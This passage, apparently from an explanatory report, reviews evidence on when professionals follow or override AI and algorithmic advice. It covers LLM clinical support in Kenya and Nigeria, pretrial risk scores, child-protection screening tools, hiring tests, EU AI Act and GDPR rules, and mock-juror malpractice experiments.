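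Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and the tests they ordered for 33%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. In a survey at the end, 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice, and all 19 wanted to use it again.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The LLM reduced this by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a medicine or care instruction that the patient needed, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians thought were of little use.

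Laboratory results were similarly mixed. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms to check whether health workers had ordered tests for the right people. After receiving the LLM's comments, health workers removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. But they added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each was positive.

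In one case, the LLM advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test, which would have been positive, and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The advice was sensible, but the health worker's response made the plan worse.

### Good and bad recommendations

The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to judge whether each recommendation would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Of the recommendations that health workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random.

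The researchers' averages also make it possible to calculate how often health workers followed each kind of recommendation.

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
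| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Health workers were better at judging recommendations about prescriptions and patient advice than they were at judging recommendations overall. They showed almost no ability to choose between good and bad recommendations about tests, perhaps because an extra test seems harmless.

Even their selectivity about prescriptions brought only a small benefit, because the unhelpful changes they adopted offset many of the helpful ones. For every 100 patients, they adopted about 25 prescription changes that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 15 that moved it further away. For tests, the figures were about 18 and 22.

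These calculations treat the physician's plan as correct, but it sometimes wasn't. Health workers also knew their plans would not determine anyone's treatment, so they may have felt less pressure to prescribe than in ordinary practice.

### When reviewers disagree about the same plans

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, two per case. They saw a clear benefit from the LLM, with the share of plans in which they found an error falling by about 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the clinic physicians saw a fall of only about four points, which could be due to chance.

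The disagreement seems to have been mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's advice led health workers to do more for them, and the academics valued this more than the treating physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the treating physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that they would keep taking the medicine or that it would help with the problem that had brought them in. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell which group was right. They had also chosen these patients because the physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change after the LLM's advice, so the gap may differ for other patients.

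The disagreement also matters for the Penda studies, because their evidence of fewer errors and better notes came from reviewers who had not examined the patients. These reviewers can recognise a plan that contradicts the notes, but if the clinician missed a symptom or did not record it, they can't easily tell that a plan consistent with the notes is wrong for the patient.

### Alerts from heart tracings

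In Kenya and Nigeria, the AI commented on decisions that clinicians had already written down. AI can also examine test results and alert doctors to patients who may need attention. Topol's *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* describes a trial of this approach at two hospitals in Taiwan. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 16,000 patients to usual care or to care in which doctors also received AI alerts about their patients' electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower in the alert group, a statistically significant difference.

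This was an unusually demanding test. Topol had just reviewed 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and reducing deaths was not the main aim of any of them. Most measured an intermediate result, such as whether doctors found a polyp in the colon.

The AI's role may partly explain the better result in Taiwan. An alert about a heart tracing can give the doctor information they had not noticed, whereas AI Consult mostly works from what the clinician has already typed. The patients also differed. Only six people died during the Penda trial, so even a very effective tool could have prevented few deaths. Without evidence of what the doctors in Taiwan did after each alert, we can't tell from the fall in deaths whether they used the AI's information as well as they could have.

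### Access and reliance

A randomised field trial can show what happens when an organisation gives its staff an AI tool, including the effects of ignored alerts, interruptions and lack of time. It does not show what would happen if staff followed the advice more often. The Penda trial, for example, randomised access to AI Consult, but clinicians chose which alerts to follow.

It would be misleading to compare patients whose clinicians followed an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. If clinicians are more likely to follow alerts about seriously ill patients, those patients may do worse than others even when the advice helps them, and the comparison would make following the AI look harmful.

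The models are also old by the time results appear. The Penda trial used a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the Nigerian study used a model from 2024. Better models would probably have helped more in Nigeria, where over a third of recommendations moved plans away from the physician's. In the Penda trial, the experts already considered nearly all the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model might make little difference there unless clinicians also became more willing to act on its advice.

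Penda could test this by giving every clinician the same AI and randomly varying how the alerts work between clinicians. For example, half the clinicians might have to give a reason for rejecting a red alert. If they followed more alerts than the other half and fewer of their patients returned with unresolved symptoms, this would be much stronger evidence that greater reliance helps patients. The recorded reasons would also help show how many of the rejections that the experts called unjustified had a good explanation.

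## Court and agency records: what happens when officials override the algorithm

In the Penda trial, experts had to judge from the notes whether clinicians were right to reject an alert. Courts and child protection agencies often record the algorithm's score, the official's decision and what happened afterwards, so researchers can compare thousands of overrides with later events. These decisions had real consequences, and researchers did not plant the errors. Most of the tools are simple statistical formulas, but officials have the same final authority as they do with newer AI.

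### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is resolved. The judge may accept a promise to return, require a deposit of money (bail) or keep the defendant in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

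In that city, a pretrial services agency prepares a report on each defendant. A formula adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and previous convictions to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain the defendant, and a lower one to a recommendation to release, often with regular check-ins.

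The report also contains details that the formula doesn't use, such as a description of the charges and any sign that the defendant threatens a witness. Judges generally make up their minds from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes.

The algorithm's recommendation influences the judges' decisions. Release rates fall by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detain. But the judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

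### Why overrides are hard to grade

If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court will find out whether that person misses a hearing or is arrested again. If the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can find out what that person would have done. The records therefore contain outcomes for lenient overrides but not for harsh ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

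Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had a good reason to detain them. But without any assumption, they can conclude very little. When Angelova and colleagues tried the best and worst possible outcomes for every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

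Judges also differ in how cautious they are. A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even if the judge has no skill at predicting who is dangerous. A fair test has to separate a judge's caution from skill at prediction.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems in three steps:

1. They held the release rate constant. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge's caution or leniency then makes no difference to the comparison.
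2. They used other judges' records to estimate the missing outcomes. Judges who work similar shifts receive similar defendants, because the assignment of cases is close to random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their records show how such people behave, including people whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.
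3. They repeated this for a range of scores and compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's, allowing for luck.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a hearing or are arrested. The algorithm would have released a slightly different group of 80, and other judges' records suggest that 12 of them would have missed a hearing or been arrested. By that estimate, the judge's overrides led to two more cases of misconduct with the same number of people released.

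Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. About 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

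The comparison with the algorithm is more certain than the comparison with chance. The average increase of 2.4 points has a margin of error of about one point, while the 69% figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Even with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so other goals, such as preventing violence rather than missed hearings, don't seem to explain the result. Racial fairness doesn't seem to explain it either, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

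All of these judges saw the scores, so the study can't show how well they would have done without the scores. The scores may have improved their decisions, even though most judges would have done better still by following them more closely.

### When the recommendation changes but the prediction does not

A recommendation can affect officials even if it tells them nothing new about the case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky that makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011, the state also recommended that judges not require money bail when the risk was low or moderate, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same.

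Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 50% in the cases with the new recommendation, and by about 40% in cases just below the boundary between moderate and high risk.

The recommendation may not explain all of this, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary.

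Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so the risk level gave the judge almost no new information. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's proposed explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. The public may blame the judge if a released defendant commits a crime, but if an official recommendation supported the release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation.

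Suppose, for example, that a judge considers being blamed for a defendant's crime four times as bad as requiring bail. The judge will then be lenient whenever the risk of a crime is below 25%. If a recommendation reduces the blame to two and a half times as bad, that threshold rises to 40%. Defendants with risks between 25% and 40% now avoid bail, even though neither the judge's view of their risk nor the judge's trust in the prediction has changed.

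People can rely more on an algorithm without trusting it more. Eckhardt and colleagues imagined a judge who distrusted a score but used it to shift some of the responsibility, and fear of malpractice suits may affect doctors in a similar way.

Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because court records contain judges' decisions but not their reasons. The recommendation may also have worked as a convenient default, or shown judges what their superiors expected. Some judges may have trusted the prediction more because they took the state's endorsement as a sign that it was reliable. This is less likely for the defendants with no risk factors, since judges hardly needed a prediction for them.

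### A randomised trial with one judge

A randomised trial can show more directly whether scores change decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin. They used the Public Safety Assessment, a common risk score based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even.

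The first results covered 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 people in each group, about 75%, on a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge had not seen.

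| Judge's decision | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Required cash bail (in all cases) | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it. The share of defendants who had to pay bail hardly changed, so the recommendation seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many.

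Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these changes did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Printouts were assigned to cases at random, so the groups with and without them should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If the printout had helped the judge identify those people, fewer of the people released on signature bonds would have offended, without more people who would not have offended having to pay bail.

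They also estimated that always following the recommendation would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended. An LLM also did worse than the judge. These results seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges.

However, Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the algorithm's recommendations as issued, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. In Dane County, the recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A formula can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. An official who overrides it to be more lenient may then be right even without knowing anything about the defendant that the formula missed.

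The trial also involved only one judge. Another judge in Dane County might have gained more from the printout, or used it worse, since the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed greatly in skill.

### How typical these results are

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One analysis they describe pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

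Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the influence of recommendations fell over time, whereas we would expect it to rise if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves. The Virginia judges' overrides were not necessarily an improvement, though, because when they departed from the recommendation, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

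Frequent overrides are also limited evidence against over-reliance, because a person can follow an algorithm at about the right overall rate but in the wrong cases, as in the earlier worked example. Albright's study, which the review did not cover, suggests that the effect can be much larger when a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame.

### Overriding faulty scores in child protection

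Evidence from child protection is more favourable to overrides. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses official records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For cases with the highest predicted risk of removal from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

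The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, partly because the database was returning zeros for information it held. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff saw and did. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

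The staff had good ways to notice a problem. They knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could see when a low score conflicted with a long history of concern.

This study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it was accurate about the child. The results therefore show that staff compensated for faulty data, but not that children were safer as a result. Most of the errors were also small.

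De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the tool as a measure of trust in it. A worker may believe a score of 19 accurately reflects a family's history and still decide not to investigate because the caller described nothing dangerous, or because an investigator visited last week.

Staff also seem to have corrected some of the tool's bias. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that following the Allegheny tool's predictions would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken predictions. The paper also describes other research in which call screeners had little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a game of trying to figure it out. Their distrust may have helped them catch its mistakes, but the research did not test this.

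Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, cite a later evaluation which found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals from home. Both findings can be true, because workers with the tool may treat families more equally than the tool would alone and more equally than workers did before they had it.

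Some overrides may have been right because the tool predicted the wrong thing. The tool's first version estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home and the risk that someone would report the family again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A worker who discounted such a score would have appeared to reject accurate advice.

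### Better decisions without following the score

The strongest evidence that officials can add something to a score comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years.

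The score summarised past records and did not include the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to use it, but training examples showed why they should not base the decision on it alone. For instance, a child with no previous reports would have a low score, but the law would still require an investigation if the caller clearly described sexual abuse.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, showed a small but statistically significant improvement. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

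The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not carry out more investigations, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the corresponding children in the comparison group, although this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited.

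The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, the notes were more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, which fits this explanation. But reminding teams to consider the family's history might have had a similar effect.

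If the researchers had measured only how often the teams followed the score, they would have concluded that the score made no difference. A score can improve decisions by directing people's attention to other information, even if they never adopt its ranking. The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, but the researchers' simulations suggest that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have.

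In a second trial, officials did act on the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of giving risk scores to supervisors in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors with the scores provided more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. New reports are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on someone noticing and calling. In the Colorado trial, reports did not fall significantly even though hospital visits suggested that children were safer.

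Scores don't always have such effects. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, screening teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. They compared decisions in the two sessions using about 130,000 records. When they could see the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive type of investigation. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports and faded over time. Vaithianathan has helped to develop tools of this kind, including the one in Colorado, so bias in favour of the technology is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

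### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Companies also have to decide how much discretion to allow. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers could overrule recommendations about job applicants. Managers who often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse hires overall.

The result suggests that many managers were acting on mistaken impressions or personal preferences. If most overrides had drawn on useful knowledge about the applicants, we would expect the opposite result. A manager who hired a low-scoring applicant after noticing in an interview that the person was unusually capable should have ended up with better staff.

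But a correlation across managers can have other causes. A manager with an unpopular vacancy, for example, might have to overrule the test to fill it and also end up with weaker staff. Outcomes are also missing for the applicants whom managers rejected.

The override rate was also a poor guide to the quality of judges' decisions in the mid-Atlantic court. Judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A cap on overrides would have restricted the best judges about as much as the others.

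### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Good overrides usually depend on relevant information that the algorithm lacks, but officials must also weigh that information well. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city received the same kind of report, but the less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct, and too little to warning signs such as a threat to a witness. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

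When the researchers surveyed the judges, the less accurate ones placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones placed more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the more accurate group. These comparisons are only suggestive because the estimates for individual judges were imprecise.

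Child protection staff had an advantage over the judges. The main thing their scores left out was the new allegation, which is obviously relevant to whether a child is in danger. The Colorado teams also knew about this omission, so they knew what they were supposed to add. Judges who are told only to use discretion have to work out which details matter, and few learn what would have happened if they had released the people they detained.

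Other good overrides correct a fault in the tool. The Allegheny staff compensated for missing data, and the judge in Dane County compensated for recommendations that called for bail too often. Organisations can fix such faults once they find them, but the same overrides may then do more harm than good. For example, a judge who had learned to ignore half the recommendations for bail would need to stop doing so if the county made the tool's recommendations less severe.

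Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions by deferring to the algorithm more often, but the best 10% would have made worse ones, so greater trust in the score would help some officials and harm others. Even with more than three years of records, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify which judges belonged to which group. A court might therefore do better to regulate the reasons for overrides than to decide which judges may make them. It could require judges to record a reason for each override and train them to disregard reasons that have not predicted misconduct in the past, such as an out-of-state address.

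## Law, liability and case reports: who answers for the decision

A judge or social worker with final authority has to answer for the decision, whether it follows the algorithm or departs from it. Law affects how professionals use that authority by determining what they must be able to do with an AI system, what their organisation must explain, and who pays if the decision harms someone.

### What the AI Act requires

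The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education, policing, courts and medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
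- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 is mainly about design, so a hospital could buy a compliant system whose users never override it. Qazi and colleagues' first trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that being aware of automation bias is weak protection against it. Regulators could still ask for more, because people can arguably oversee a system "effectively" only if they catch its errors in tests.

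Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt policing and border control.

None of these rules apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards for complying with them are still unfinished.

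### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued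 that its clients made the actual decisions.

The court considered three conditions. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA had produced this probability automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

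Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would be unable to get their score explained. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The result depends on a factual finding about what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). What matters is whether bank staff rely on the score, regardless of whether they trust it. If they had overridden low scores as often as the mid-Atlantic judges overrode recommendations to detain, it would be much harder to treat the score as the decision.

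The judgment sets no percentage, however, and a high rate of agreement does not necessarily mean bad decisions. Staff might nearly always follow a score because it is very accurate. A lender might also try to avoid the rule by telling staff to overrule a few scores, which would not improve its decisions.

Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

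### Who has to explain what

The two laws create different duties to explain. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system.

| Rule | Who explains | Who receives the explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The company that supplies the system | The person overseeing it | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
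| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can include a company like SCHUFA | The person affected | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences |

It is unclear when people can first use the right in Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not mention Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the section defining them does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

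Explanations did little to improve users' decisions in experiments, but they serve a different purpose for loan applicants, who can check them against their own history. If OQ learned that an unpaid bill had lowered her score, she could check whether she had paid it, which a loan officer with the same explanation might be unable to do.

### The same treatment, judged more harshly

In American malpractice law, liability usually depends on whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Legal scholars have warned that this test would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, because juries would blame them for departing from standard care.

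Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion. Each read about a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

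In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

The table groups the ratings by the dose the doctor gave, so each row compares the same treatment and the same harm.

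| Who judged | Dose given | Rating if the AI had advised that dose | Rating if the AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2020 | High | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, 2023 | High | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors | High | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
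| German adults | High | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

In all eight rows, the doctor looked more reasonable with the AI's support, but two of the German differences could easily be due to chance (doctors judging the standard dose and adults judging the high dose). The AI's support also seems to have made up for departing from standard care. In 2023, US adults rated a doctor who gave the high dose on the AI's advice about as reasonable as one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice.

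Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication. The pattern was the same, but the penalty for going against the AI was about a third as large, at 0.42 points instead of 1.22. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports on experiments with mock jurors and radiologists. Its main figures come from a study in the journal *NEJM AI* that Brown University had described more than a year earlier in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

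In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with only half when the AI had missed it too. In a second case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged and the patient died; 78.7% sided against the radiologist.

Information about the AI's error rate made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Error rates matter for false alarms too. If only one in ten of an AI's flags is right, a good radiologist has to reject most of them, but a juror who hears about one correct flag may not realise this.

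Whether the radiologist first read the scan without AI also mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Michael Bernstein of Brown, who also led the *NEJM AI* study, and colleagues presented 282 people with another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

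The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were apparently rewarding a more careful process. That process may not prevent mistakes, however. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept it when it was wrong. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to protect itself in court without making its diagnoses more accurate.

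All of these experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But Bettelheim reports few precedents for AI and malpractice, so mock jurors provide some of the best evidence available.

### Following advice without trusting it

These results suggest why a doctor might follow AI advice that they think is worse for the patient. Suppose a doctor believes that the AI's plan has a 5% chance of causing harm and that their own plan has a 4% chance. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues and that jurors respond as they did to the brain bleed, siding with the patient 50% of the time if the doctor agreed with the AI and 73% if the doctor did not. The doctor is then less likely to lose a lawsuit by following the AI's plan (5% × 50% = 2.5%) than by following their own (4% × 73% ≈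 2.9%).

But if the doctor thought the AI's plan had a 10% chance of causing harm, following it would bring a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit, well above the 2.9% for rejecting it. With these figures, fear of a lawsuit is a reason to follow the AI only if its plan is less than about one and a half times as risky as the doctor's. Tobia and colleagues also note that a doctor who is confident that the advice would do harm should not follow it just for the legal protection.

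The pressure to follow an AI flag may be greater in radiology, where doing so often means ordering another scan. An unnecessary scan costs money and worries the patient but seldom leads to a lawsuit. Bernstein told Axios that one concern is an increase in this kind of "defensive medicine".

Lawsuits also cover only the overrides that went badly, because nobody has a reason to sue a doctor who prevents harm by rejecting wrong advice from an AI. Albright's findings suggest that judges respond to a similar fear of blame, so doctors and judges who often agree with the AI could be doing so partly to protect themselves.

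The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If the shield covered only doctors who followed the AI, it could give them more reason to defer to it. Covering reasonable overrides as well would avoid this, but doctors who face less liability might also check the AI's advice less carefully.

### Patients and the contradicted doctor

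Patients may also lose confidence in doctors who disagree with an AI. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State-led experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

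Agreement made the recommendation more credible. Disagreement made participants think the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex more human-like. The increase in uncertainty was strongest among those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people.

It is often reasonable to feel less certain when two advisers disagree. Calling the doctor lazy is harder to justify, since asking for a second opinion takes extra effort. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from patients unlike this one. The experiment involved no human doctor and covered only everyday stress, so patients with a long-standing family doctor or a serious illness might react differently.

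### Do oversight rules control the tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good, for two reasons. First, most people can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and seldom make decisions more accurate. Second, the policies still make algorithms look safe. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame an employee who had little control over the tool.

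Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted the tool.

Much of the evidence supports the first criticism, including the Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination and the records of the mid-Atlantic judges. The Allegheny staff are an exception, but they don't contradict Green's argument, because an agency whose staff catch a tool's errors could provide the evidence that Green wants.

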